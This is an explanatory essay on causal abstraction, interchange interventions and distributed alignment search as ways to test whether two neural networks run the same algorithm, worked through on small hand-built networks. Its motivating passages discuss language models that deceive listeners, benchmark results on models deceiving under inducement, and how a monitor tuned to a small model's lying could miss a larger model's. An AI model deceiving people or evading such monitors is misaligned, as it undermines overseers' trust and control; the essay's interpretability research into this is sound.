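# Causal Abstraction as a Test of Whether Two Neural Networks Run the Same Algorithm

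## What it means to ask whether two networks run the same algorithm

Causal abstraction is a mathematical account of when a simple description, with a handful of parts and rules, is correct about cause and effect in a system with far more parts. It began as a general theory of causal models, with examples such as gases and elections. Since 2020 researchers have also used it to study neural networks, because it gives a definite meaning to the claim that a network runs a particular algorithm. It also suggests testing whether two networks run the same algorithm by checking whether one simple description fits both.

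That further claim matters when a behaviour changes as models grow. Suppose a small language model tells crude lies and a larger one tells skilful lies. Deception here means making a false or misleading statement because of what misleading the listener achieves. The larger model may do what the small one does, with more knowledge and better prose, or it may do something else. For example, the small model might produce a stock denial whenever a question touches on wrongdoing, while the larger one works out what the listener already knows and chooses its statement to suit.

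Existing results leave open whether two networks that produce deceptive outputs run the same algorithm. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-4 carried out deception strategies while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios, and says it is unclear whether size, memorised data or newer training methods explain the difference. Capability doesn't reliably predict deception either. In *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, stronger models generally deceived less under inducement in tool-use tasks and, if anything, slightly more in coding. A process that isn't deceptive can also produce outputs that look deceptive. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It trades and denies it a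 quarter of the time, but no part of the system selects the denial for its effect on anyone.

### Same answers, different procedures

Two different procedures can check whether a list of ten whole numbers, each from 1 to 10, is a permutation of 1 to 10, meaning that every number appears exactly once. One sorts the list and compares the result with the sequence 1 to 10. The other goes through the list, recording each number, and answers "no" if one repeats. The second procedure works because ten numbers with no repeats, drawn from ten possible values, must include every value.

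The two procedures agree on all ten billion such lists, so a tester who saw only lists and answers could try every one and still not know which procedure was running. Timing might reveal the procedure in an ordinary program, but a typical network does the same amount of arithmetic for each of these lists. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built networks that run procedures of both sorts, to check a method for telling such networks apart.

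Computer scientists call two programs extensionally equivalent if they compute the same function. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) rejects this as far too coarse a standard for calling two algorithms the same. Its example is finding the cheapest set of links that connects a group of points, where a fast method and a brute-force search through every possibility return the same answer but are different algorithms. Requiring identical code is too strict, since renaming a variable would then create a new algorithm.

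The gap also appears in networks that learn their procedure through training. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Small changes to the training settings led to qualitatively different procedures. Both main types of network place the numbers around a circle, but "Clock" networks add the two angles, while "Pizza" networks take the midpoint of the straight line between the two points and compute the answer from it. Some networks ran more than one procedure in parallel.

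### Networks and activations

Telling such procedures apart requires looking inside the network. A neural network is a long arithmetic formula arranged in stages, called layers. Numbers go in, each layer computes a new row of numbers from earlier ones, and the last row is the output. The places that hold these numbers are called units, and the values they hold for a given input are called activations. A typical unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

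A small network can compute the distance between two numbers. One unit subtracts the second number from the first, another subtracts the first from the second, and both replace a negative result with zero. For the inputs 3 and 5, their activations are 0 and 2, which the output unit adds to get 2. In a language model, the input is text split into words and pieces of words. The network computes a long row of activations for each piece at every layer, then outputs a score for each possible next piece.

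Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in a sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since we have its weights and can compute everything it does. But we lack a description that a person can follow. They place such a description at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, above the individual numbers and below the record of inputs and outputs.

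### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each computed from others by a stated rule, in which any variable can also be set by hand. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs. The variable for light in the room is 1 if either bulb is on or daylight comes through the window, and 0 otherwise.

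Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a chosen value while every other variable keeps following its own rule. Unscrewing a bulb, for example, sets it to "off". In the model, if both bulbs are on at night, unscrewing one leaves the room lit and unscrewing both leaves it dark. If the two bulbs always went on and off together, someone who only watched could not tell whether both of them lit the room or only one.

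A neural network already fits the definition, with its units as the variables and its weighted sums as the rules. If we hold the second unit of the distance network at 0, the output drops from 2 to 0 for inputs 3 and 5 but stays at 2 for inputs 5 and 3. So the second unit affects the output only when the second number is larger, as we would expect from how the network computes distance.

The choice of value is less obvious in a large network, where an arbitrary number may be one that the unit never takes when the network runs normally. In an interchange intervention, the researcher instead takes the value from another run. The researcher runs the system on one input, the source, and records the value of some variable, then runs it on a different input, the base, sets that variable to the recorded value, and lets the run finish.

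*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, then adds the third to their sum. The corresponding causal model computes $S = x + y$ and outputs $S + z$. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). On the base input, the causal model computes $S = 3$ and outputs 6. Setting $S$ to 9, its value on the source input, changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the model's normal output for either input.

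We then make the same change in the network. We record the activations of the units that supposedly hold the partial sum when the input is (4, 5, 6), and put those activations into the run on (1, 2, 3). The hypothesis predicts an output of 12. If the output is still 6, the change made no difference. If it is 15, the chosen units seem to carry the whole total from (4, 5, 6).

One such success proves little, because a network that adds the numbers in a different order can give the same result. Suppose the network adds the last two numbers first, and the chosen units hold $y + z$. The swap then gives 1 + 11, which is also 12. A source of (4, 5, 9) separates the two hypotheses, since the swap should give 12 if the units hold $x + y$ and 15 if they hold $y + z$. The 2021 paper therefore requires the model and the network to agree for every pair of base and source, which means a million pairs when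 each input is a digit from 0 to 9. It also requires a matching result for the units that supposedly carry $z$.

Interchange interventions test whether the units that encode a quantity affect the network's output, which an older method, probing, does not. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity off a network's activations. It may find the partial sum in units that have no effect on the output. An interchange intervention on those units would leave the total at 6.

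The same tool separates the two permutation procedures. Suppose the base is the numbers 1 to 10 in order, and the source is 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Both lists are permutations, so both procedures answer "yes" to each. If we stop the tally procedure after the fifth number of the base and swap in the source's tally, which holds 6 to 10, the answer changes to "no" because the next number in the base is 6, which is already in the tally. If we swap the source's sorted list into the sorting procedure, the answer stays "yes" because the base's sorted list is identical.

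However, the two procedures can have more in common when sorting is divided into smaller steps than when it counts as a single step. Suppose the sorting step inserts the numbers one at a time into a growing sorted list. Swapping that half-built list after five numbers would also produce a "no".

### The proposed criterion

The proposal, informally, is that two networks run the same algorithm if the same high-level model describes both. A high-level model is a small, readable causal model that someone offers as the algorithm. It describes a network if each of its variables has a counterpart among the network's activations and intervening on that counterpart has the effect the model predicts. The counterparts can differ between networks. For example, one network that adds numbers might hold its partial sum in a few units of an early layer, and another might spread it over hundreds of units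 in a much later layer.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of high-level model. A model with only an input and an output fits any two networks that give the same answers. Geiger and colleagues (2023) classify behavioural tests as this case, abstraction by a chain of two variables. A model with one variable for every unit would fit hardly any network but the one it came from. A useful verdict requires a model between these extremes and has to name it, since the two networks are the same only as far as that model describes them.

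Whether the Clock and Pizza networks run the same algorithm can depend on the level of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both procedures carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, which narrows down the answer by combining several coarse clues about where on the circle it lies. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of linked points, which is the same algorithm whether the programmer stores the points in a linked list or a queue. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) supports this view with equations that describe the internal geometry of Pizza networks as a flattened version of a doughnut-shaped surface. The 2023 finding is compatible with this view, because adding angles and taking midpoints are different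 operations, and a high-level model that includes that step will still distinguish the networks.

Some computer scientists doubt that there is a single right level. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise relation captures the everyday notion of "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version replaces the larger number with the remainder after division by the smaller. For 48 and 18 this leaves 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and 6 divides 12, so the answer is 6. The other version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so it passes through 30 and 18 before reaching 12 and 18. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are the same algorithm, and the difference disappears on a machine that divides by repeated subtraction.

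Causal abstraction does not refute that argument. Researchers must first choose a level of description, and the method then gives a definite answer at that level. It does not establish whether two networks run the same algorithm independent of any description. This is probably acceptable for the two lying models. To find out whether both choose their statements based on what the listener believes, researchers can write a high-level model with a variable for the listener's belief and test both networks against it.

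Analysing the internals of a large model takes a great deal of work. Sun and Toneva suggest that if a small model is equivalent to a large one in this sense, an analysis of the small one could interpret the large one too. A researcher who had found how the small model lies would know which variables to look for in the large one, but would still have to locate them there. If the two models were not equivalent, a monitor designed around the small model's way of lying could be checking for something that the large model does not compute.

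### Where the idea came from

Before the theory was applied to neural networks, Rubenstein and colleagues asked when a detailed causal model and a coarse one describe the same system, as a model of gas molecules and a model of temperature and pressure do. Their example of a failure is total cholesterol, which combines two types of cholesterol with opposite effects on heart disease. Trials of diets that raised the total therefore gave conflicting results. The effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which type goes up, so it is a bad high-level variable.

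In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argued that the 2017 definition was too permissive because it could link models that seem significantly different. They proposed a series of stricter definitions. The strictest, constructive abstraction, divides the low-level variables into groups and represents each group with one high-level variable. For example, a political analyst might replace 99 individual voters with the vote totals of three blocs.

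Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) then applied interchange interventions to a language model in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They studied BERT, which they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The children are not holding plants" implies "the children are not holding flowers", but if "not" is removed from both, the second sentence implies the first. Their candidate algorithm finds the relation between the two nouns and reverses it if the sentence contains a "not". They swapped activations at one promising location for every pair of their 2,678 examples, about seven million swaps. The network matched the algorithm perfectly within several groups of examples. The largest group had 98 examples, far more than expected by chance but a small part of the data, though their search could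 have missed larger groups. They described the method as "not yet formally grounded".

The 2021 paper with the adding network grounded interchange interventions in constructive abstraction. It also applied the same family of high-level models to two networks on a harder task, with sentences like "every baker eats no bread". A network based on BERT answered 88% of the test questions correctly, and its internals partly matched the proposed algorithm. An LSTM, an older type of network, answered 46% correctly and showed none of the algorithm's structure.

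## The formal definition, worked through on a small network

The 2021 comparison of BERT with the LSTM relied on a definition of a complete match between a network and an algorithm. Several such definitions now exist, all based on the same equation. Their requirements are easiest to see in a network small enough to check by hand.

### A circuit and a network for the same task

The task is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both are mismatched, and "no" if only one pair matches. For example, a pair of circles and a pair of squares get a "yes". Psychologists use the task to test abstract thought in infants and animals. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but some animals, such as pigeons, have not.

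Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the obvious algorithm as a circuit, $M$. Its inputs $A_1, A_2, A_3, A_4$ are each 0 or 1, and it has three rules:

$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad O = [B_1 = B_2]$$

A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. So $B_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches, $B_2$ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the output $O$ is 1 ("yes") if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

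They also build a network by hand, $N$, with four input units, two hidden layers of four units each and one output unit:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_1), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(hW_2), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(gW_3)$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero. The weight matrices are

$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} K & 0 \\ 0 & K \end{bmatrix} \qquad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} r \\ r \\ s \\ s \end{bmatrix} \qquad W_3 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ -0.99 \\ -0.99 \end{bmatrix}$$

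In $W_1$, each 0 is a two-by-two block of zeros, and $K$ is the block

$$K = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The first two rows of $W_2$ are both $r = (1, -1, 1, 0)$, and the last two are both $s = (-1, 1, 0, 1)$.

The network's answer is "yes" if $y = 0$ and "no" if $y$ is positive.

The first layer is two copies of the distance network from earlier. Units $h_1$ and $h_2$ subtract the first pair's numbers in either order, so their sum is the distance $p = |x_1 - x_2|$. Units $h_3$ and $h_4$ do the same for the second pair, with sum $q = |x_3 - x_4|$. The second layer then computes $p - q$ and $q - p$, with negative results set to zero, and passes $p$ and $q$ along unchanged. Put together, the output is

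$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\big)$$

When every input is 0 or 1, $p$ and $q$ can only be 0 or 1. If both are 0, then $y = 0$. If both are 1, the expression in brackets is −1.98, so $y = 0$. If one is 0 and the other is 1, then $y = 1 - 0.99 = 0.01$. The network is therefore right on all sixteen inputs.

The minus signs in $W_3$ correct a misprint in Geiger, Harding and Icard, who give the last two weights as +0.99. With those weights, two mismatched pairs would give $y = 1.98$ and the wrong answer, "no". *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, has the same misprint in the matrix for a larger version of the network, but its formula for the output subtracts the two terms.

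### Exact transformation

The equation behind all of the definitions comes from Rubenstein and colleagues. Take a low-level model $L$ and a high-level model $H$. Write $L_i$ for the low-level model after an intervention $i$, and $\mathrm{Run}(L_i)$ for the values that all its variables then take. We need two maps. One, $\tau$, converts a state of $L$ into a state of $H$. The other, $\omega$, converts an intervention on $L$ into an intervention on $H$. Then $H$ is an exact transformation of $L$ if

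$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In words, running the low-level model under an intervention and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the high-level model. For a heated gas, we could work out how every molecule moves and then compute the temperature, or we could apply the heating directly to a model of temperature and pressure. If the second model is an exact transformation of the first, the two routes agree.

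There are two side conditions. First, every intervention on $H$ must correspond to at least one on $L$. Second, the map $\omega$ must preserve inclusion between interventions. If one low-level intervention removes a light bulb and another removes that bulb and a second one, the high-level counterpart of the larger intervention must include that of the smaller. Rubenstein and colleagues stated the equation for probability distributions. The version above is for systems without randomness, and Geiger and colleagues use it for neural networks.

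This definition is too permissive, as Beckers and Halpern showed with deliberately contrived examples. If the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, and the background conditions never vary, then any two models are exact transformations of each other. A less extreme example has two models with variables $X_1$ and $X_2$. In the first model, $X_2$ copies $X_1$. In the second, $X_2$ does not depend on $X_1$. Suppose we may set only $X_1$ in the first model, and may only set both variables to the same value in the second. Every permitted intervention then leaves the two variables equal, and each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though $X_1$ affects $X_2$ in only one of them. This happens because the definition places no limit on which interventions we pair, so we can match setting $X_1$ in the first model with setting both variables in the second.

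### Constructive abstraction

Constructive abstraction removes that freedom by deriving both maps from a grouping of the low-level variables. Each high-level variable $Z$ has its own group $\Pi_Z$ of low-level variables. Groups can't overlap, and low-level variables that belong to no group are ignored. For each group, a map $\pi_Z$ converts the values of its members into a value of $Z$. These maps determine $\tau$. They also determine $\omega$, because setting all the members of a group corresponds to setting $Z$ to the value $\pi_Z$ gives. If the equation above holds with this $\tau$ and $\omega$, $H$ is a constructive abstraction of $L$.

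For the equality network, the grouping is as follows.

| Variable in $M$ | Units in $N$ | How to read its value |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1, \dots, A_4$ | $x_1, \dots, x_4$ | the same number |
| $B_1$ | $h_1, h_2$ | (0, 0) means 1; (1, 0) and (0, 1) mean 0 |
| $B_2$ | $h_3, h_4$ | as for $B_1$ |
| $O$ | $y$ | 0 means 1; a positive number means 0 |
| none | $g_1, \dots, g_4$ | ignored |

Geiger and colleagues prove that any such grouping can be broken down into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. Here we drop the second hidden layer, merge $h_1$ and $h_2$ into a single variable, and then merge its values (1, 0) and (0, 1), since the circuit doesn't depend on which of two different objects has the larger number.

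Now we try an interchange intervention. The base is (1, 1, 0, 1), a matching pair followed by a mismatched one. The source is (1, 0, 0, 0), a mismatched pair followed by a matching one. We run the network on the base but set $h_1$ and $h_2$ to the values they take on the source.

| Run | $h$ | $p$, $q$ | $y$ | Network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 0$: no |
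| Source | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | $B_1 = 0$, $B_2 = 1$: no |
| Base with $h_1, h_2$ from source | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 1 | 0 | yes | $B_1 = 0$, $B_2 = 0$: yes |

Each input gets a "no" on its own, and the combination gets a "yes", as the circuit predicts. The swap makes the first pair count as mismatched, like the second, so the two pairs now agree.

A complete check would test every base with every choice of source for each pair, which makes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations. We can skip it here because the swapped units hold a distance of 0 or 1 whatever the sources, and the output depends only on the two distances. The four cases worked out above therefore cover every combination, and $M$ is a constructive abstraction of $N$. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* takes three shapes as inputs instead of two numbers, which gives 531,441 combinations, and Geiger and colleagues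 verify the match with code.

The network matches the circuit only in states that it can reach. Suppose we set $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 3 by hand. No input produces this state, because at least one of the two units is always zero. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the map for $B_1$ as a check on whether the units are equal, so (3, 3) would mean "same". But the network adds the units and gets a distance of 6. If the second pair matches, $y$ is $6 - 5.94 = 0.06$ and the network's answer is "no", where the circuit would give "yes". The map therefore has to leave (3, 3) undefined. Beckers and Halpern's original definition did not allow this, because it required the map to cover every possible value. Geiger and colleagues relaxed that requirement. Interchange interventions stay within the relaxed definition because every value they insert comes from a real run.

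The match also depends on which inputs we allow. The network's units can hold any real number, and the circuit's rules make sense for any numbers too. Suppose both pairs are mismatched, so the right answer is "yes", and $p$ is the larger distance. The network answers "no" when

$$p - q > 0.99\,(p + q), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > 199\,q$$

So the network fails when one pair's difference exceeds 199 times the other's. With the input (200, 0, 1, 0), for example, $y = 199 - 0.99 \times 201 = 0.01$, and the answer is "no". This never happens if the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 199, so the abstraction is exact. If we also allow 200, $M$ is no longer a constructive abstraction of the network.

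Under the strict definition, the network implements a different circuit on extreme inputs, one whose rule for $O$ includes the 199-fold exception. The network always follows that circuit correctly, so the definition doesn't allow us to say that it still runs $M$ and makes a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a similar case and suggest that the simpler, slightly wrong model may still be the better explanation, because it might predict more or because the larger system might treat the odd answers as errors and correct them. In practice, researchers accept imperfect matches and score them, usually by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions on which the network's output equals the model's prediction.

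### Alignment maps

The equality network was designed to store $B_1$ in two units that do nothing else. Training tends instead to spread each quantity over many units and mix several quantities in each unit, leaving no group of units that holds one quantity alone.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example, a network that outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

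$$u_1 = 0.94\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2, \qquad u_2 = -0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network outputs 1 if $1.28\,u_1 + 0.60\,u_2 = 2$ (weights rounded). This sum undoes the rotation and equals $x_1 + x_2$. The high-level model has a variable $B_1$ that copies the first input, a variable $B_2$ that copies the second, and an output that is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 1.

Treating $u_1$ as the counterpart of $B_1$ fails under an interchange intervention. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Setting $B_1$ to its source value makes both variables 1, so the high-level model outputs 1. In the network, $u_1$ changes from 0.34 to 0.94 while $u_2$ stays at 0.94. The sum is about 1.77, and the network outputs 0. Treating $u_2$ as the counterpart of $B_1$ also fails.

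To fix this, we rotate the coordinates back by 20 degrees before swapping. In the new coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). We swap the first coordinate, which gives (1, 1), and rotate the result forward again to get $u_1 = 1.28$ and $u_2 = 0.60$. Both units had to change, although we intervened on only one quantity. The output is now 1, as predicted.

The rotation is an alignment map, an invertible re-description of a network's activations. Philosophers call it a translation. If $\varphi$ is an alignment map and $F$ stands for all of $L$'s rules together, the re-described model $\varphi(L)$ has the rules

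$$\varphi \circ F \circ \varphi^{-1}$$

$\varphi(L)$ converts the new description into the old one, applies the old rules, and converts the result back. This loses no information, and Geiger and colleagues prove that $\varphi(L)$ is always an exact transformation of $L$.

However, an intervention on a new variable may no longer amount to fixing an old one. For example, if we describe a number by its digits, setting the tens digit to 4 turns 273 into 243 and 518 into 548. The other digits still depend on whatever determined them before. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow operations that modify a variable's rule, provided they combine as ordinary interventions do. Operations on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second operation on the same variable must override the first. Setting digits meets both conditions, but reversing a rule's output fails the second,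 because doing it twice restores the original rule rather than leaving it reversed.

Alignment maps and groupings together give the definition that most work on neural networks now uses. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a class of permitted alignment maps. Then $H$ is an abstraction-under-translation of $L$, relative to $\mathcal{C}$, if

$$\text{there is a } \varphi \in \mathcal{C} \text{ such that } H \text{ is a constructive abstraction of } \varphi(L)$$

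In words, we may re-describe the network in one of the permitted ways, and the high-level model must then match groups of the new variables under intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this as what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains only the identity map, the definition reduces to constructive abstraction. Many researchers permit rotations, or invertible linear maps more generally. In earlier work on a network that had learned hierarchical equality through training, Geiger's group found no grouping of units that matched $M$, but found a match after rotating a hidden layer. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains an alignment map while the network stays frozen.

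Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, note that there is no consensus on which of several related definitions, including this one, suits which situation. They show that many of these definitions are versions of the same consistency equation, and they add a stricter one. Constructive abstraction compares the results of interventions on whole models, and the stricter definition also requires each rule of the high-level model to match a particular piece of the low-level model. They leave open how often typical examples would meet the stricter definition.

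### From one network to two

These definitions relate one network to one high-level model, and we can use them to make the informal criterion for two networks exact. Two networks run the same algorithm, relative to a high-level model $H$ and a class $\mathcal{C}$, if $H$ is an abstraction-under-translation of each network relative to $\mathcal{C}$. Each network may have its own alignment map and grouping, but both must share $H$, $\mathcal{C}$ and the interpretation of inputs and outputs.

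For a fixed $H$ and $\mathcal{C}$, the relation is symmetric and transitive, as we would expect of sameness. It is symmetric because the definition treats both networks alike. It is transitive because if the first network matches the second and the second matches the third, then all three implement $H$, so the first matches the third. Both properties follow easily because implementing $H$ is a property of a single network, and two networks are "the same" when both have it.

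A negative result can therefore be uninformative. A network that doesn't implement $H$ fails the test even when compared with an exact copy of itself. If neither of two lying networks implements a high-level model with a variable for the listener's belief, they could still lie in the same way, using a procedure nobody has written down. We have found a difference between two networks only when one implements $H$ and the other doesn't.

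Transitivity can fail if each pair of networks has a different high-level model. Consider three networks that add four numbers, $w + x + y + z$, and allow groupings of units but no alignment maps. The first computes $w + x$, then adds $y$, then adds $z$. The second computes $w + x$ and $y + z$ separately and adds the results. The third computes $y + z$, then adds $x$, then adds $w$. The first two share a model whose only intermediate variable is $w + x$, and the last two share one whose only intermediate variable is $y + z$. The first and third share neither model, because the first never computes $y + z$ and the third never computes $w + x$.

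A more serious problem arises if $H$ can be any model, because a model with only an input and an output fits any two networks that give the same answers. Every hidden unit then goes into the ignored set. The only interventions left are choosing an input or overwriting the output, so the equation holds whenever the model gives the same answers as the network.

Requiring an intermediate variable doesn't solve this. A model could compute the final answer, store it in a variable $Q$ and copy $Q$ to the output. The last hidden layer of any network made of successive layers determines the output, so it can serve as the counterpart of $Q$. Even networks that give different outputs can share a model if the model's output variable has only one possible value. A verdict of "same algorithm" is therefore meaningful only if the stated $H$ includes a variable that a network doesn't have to compute to get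 the right answers.

### Finer and coarser models

High-level models of a network form a hierarchy, because abstractions compose. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that composing two exact transformations gives another exact transformation, and Geiger and colleagues show how to combine two successive groupings into one. If $H$ is a constructive abstraction of $\varphi(L)$, and a coarser model $H'$ is a constructive abstraction of $H$, then $H'$ is a constructive abstraction of $\varphi(L)$. A network that implements a model therefore also implements all its coarser versions, with the same alignment map. For example, the equality network also implements the circuit we get by dropping $B_2$ from $M$ and computing the output directly from $B_1$, $A_3$ and $A_4$.

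Geiger and colleagues follow such a chain for bubble sort, which passes repeatedly through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Their most detailed model has variables for every comparison and for the numbers being carried along. Dropping both kinds of variable leaves a model that records only the state of the list after each pass. Merging the passes and keeping only the values they settle on leaves a model that maps an unsorted list to a sorted one. A network that sorts by a different method could match this last model but neither of the others.

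When we compare two networks, agreement on a fine model therefore carries over to every coarser version, and disagreement on a coarse model carries over to every finer one. It makes sense to test a coarse model first, because if only one network matches it, there is no need to test the refinements.

### A rival circuit

The class $\mathcal{C}$ matters as much as the choice of $H$. Geiger, Harding and Icard show this with a second circuit, $M^*$, which has the same inputs and gives the same answers as $M$:

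$$D_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad D_2 = \big[[A_1 = A_2] = [A_3 = A_4]\big], \qquad O = D_2$$

Here $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, just as $B_1$ does in $M$. But $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. A probe on $D_1$ would detect whether the first pair matches, but changing $D_1$ would not affect the answer because nothing uses it.

Without alignment maps, $M^*$ does not run the same algorithm as $M$. Both circuits have seven variables, so each variable of $M$ would need exactly one counterpart in $M^*$. Once the inputs and outputs are matched, either $B_1$ or $B_2$ would have to correspond to $D_1$. But changing either $B_1$ or $B_2$ in $M$ while the other is held fixed always reverses the answer, whereas changing $D_1$ in $M^*$ has no effect.

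With a suitable alignment map, it does. Keep the inputs and the output as they are, and define

$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$$

This map is invertible, since $D_2$ is 1 exactly when $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. The final answer is "yes" exactly when both pairs match or neither does, so comparing $D_1$ with $D_2$ recovers whether the second pair matches. $B_2$ therefore represents whether the second pair matches, as it should. When we rewrite the rules of $M^*$ in these variables, we get the rules of $M$.

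Setting $B_1$ to 0 in $M$ means treating the first pair as mismatched, whatever its actual values. To do the same in $M^*$, we set $D_1$ to 0 and also replace the rule for $D_2$ with "1 if $A_3$ and $A_4$ differ". Setting $B_1$ to 1 means setting $D_1$ to 1 and giving $D_2$ the rule "1 if $A_3$ and $A_4$ are equal". (The paper prints this second operation as the one for setting $B_1$ to 0.) These interventions look strange because both rewrite the part of $M^*$ that performs the whole computation, and one could object that we have put the algorithm there ourselves.

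Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that $M^*$ implements $M$, given a class $\mathcal{C}$ that contains this map. They argue that a causal explanation should let us work out what would happen if things were different and how to control the outcome. The alignment map provides both, because for every what-if question about $M$ there is an operation on $M^*$ that produces the predicted result, and these operations combine as ordinary interventions do. They also acknowledge the intuition that $M^*$ is doing something else, and attribute it to what we expect from a good explanation, above all that it should help us predict what a system will do in untested cases.

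Their example is a child who has learned the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child uses $M$ and can already tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to cope when a pair of arrows replaces the faces. The arrows only need to feed into the step that judges whether the second pair matches, and the later steps stay the same. $M^*$ has no such step. The alignment map defines a $B_2$ for the inputs it was built on, but gives little reason to expect that new kinds of objects would affect $D_2$ in the right way.

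This seems a good reason to care about which maps are in $\mathcal{C}$, even for someone who accepts the permissive definition of implementation. The usual restriction to linear maps rules out the one used here. A linear formula for $B_2$ would have to give 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are both 0, and 0 when exactly one of them is 1. The only candidate is $1 - D_1 - D_2$, which gives −1 when both are 1, but the correct value is 1. With no restriction, the definition excludes very little. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a 2025 theorem showing that, under mild conditions, every network implements every algorithm that gives the same answers.

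They doubt that one class will suit every kind of system and task. That complicates a comparison between two networks, because $\mathcal{C}$ has to be the same for both. If we allowed only rotations for a network like $N$ and arbitrary maps for a circuit like $M^*$, both would count as running $M$, but that result would depend more on the maps than on anything the two have in common.

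## Measuring approximate agreement, and where it misleads

Trained networks almost never satisfy the exact definition. A single failed swap among millions violates it, and a network that makes mistakes on its task will fail some swaps. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that turn out as the high-level model predicts.

For one high-level variable and a set $D$ of base and source pairs,

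$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \big[\, L_s(b) = H_s(b) \,\big]$$

Here $H_s(b)$ is the high-level model's output on the base $b$ when the variable is set to the value it takes on the source $s$. $L_s(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ after the matching swap in its activations, converted to the high-level model's set of answers. The square brackets again equal 1 or 0. If we intervene on several variables at once, each can have its own source.

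IIA can be well above zero even when the swapped units have no effect on the output. If $H$ predicts that 80% of the swaps leave the answer unchanged, swapping such units scores 80%, provided the network gets the base inputs right. The network's accuracy on the task also roughly limits the score, because a network that makes mistakes without a swap will usually make them with one. An IIA of 80% can therefore be close to the best achievable score or no better than swapping irrelevant units, depending on the task.

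### Distributed alignment search

The score also depends on where in the network we look for the variable. Early studies tried one group of units after another. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with DAS, which finds a rotation by gradient descent, the same gradual adjustment used to train networks.

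1. Choose a high-level model $H$ and a variable in it. Choose a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions $k$ that the variable may occupy there.
2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, carry out the interchange intervention in $H$ and record its output as the label.
3. Start with an arbitrary rotation. For each pair, rotate the layer's activations on both inputs, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back and let the network finish.
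4. Compare the network's output with the label, and adjust the rotation to make the label more likely. The network's own weights never change.
5. Compute IIA on new pairs that played no part in the training.

If the variable occupies one dimension, the swap has a simple formula. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the layer's activations on the base and the source, and let $v$ be the direction that the rotation turns into the first coordinate, written as a vector of length 1. The new activations are

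$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

So the swap changes how far the activations extend along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ alone.

Testing on new pairs matters because a rotation has so many adjustable numbers that it could fit the training pairs by accident. For a layer with 4,096 units, the rotation is a matrix with 16.8 million entries.

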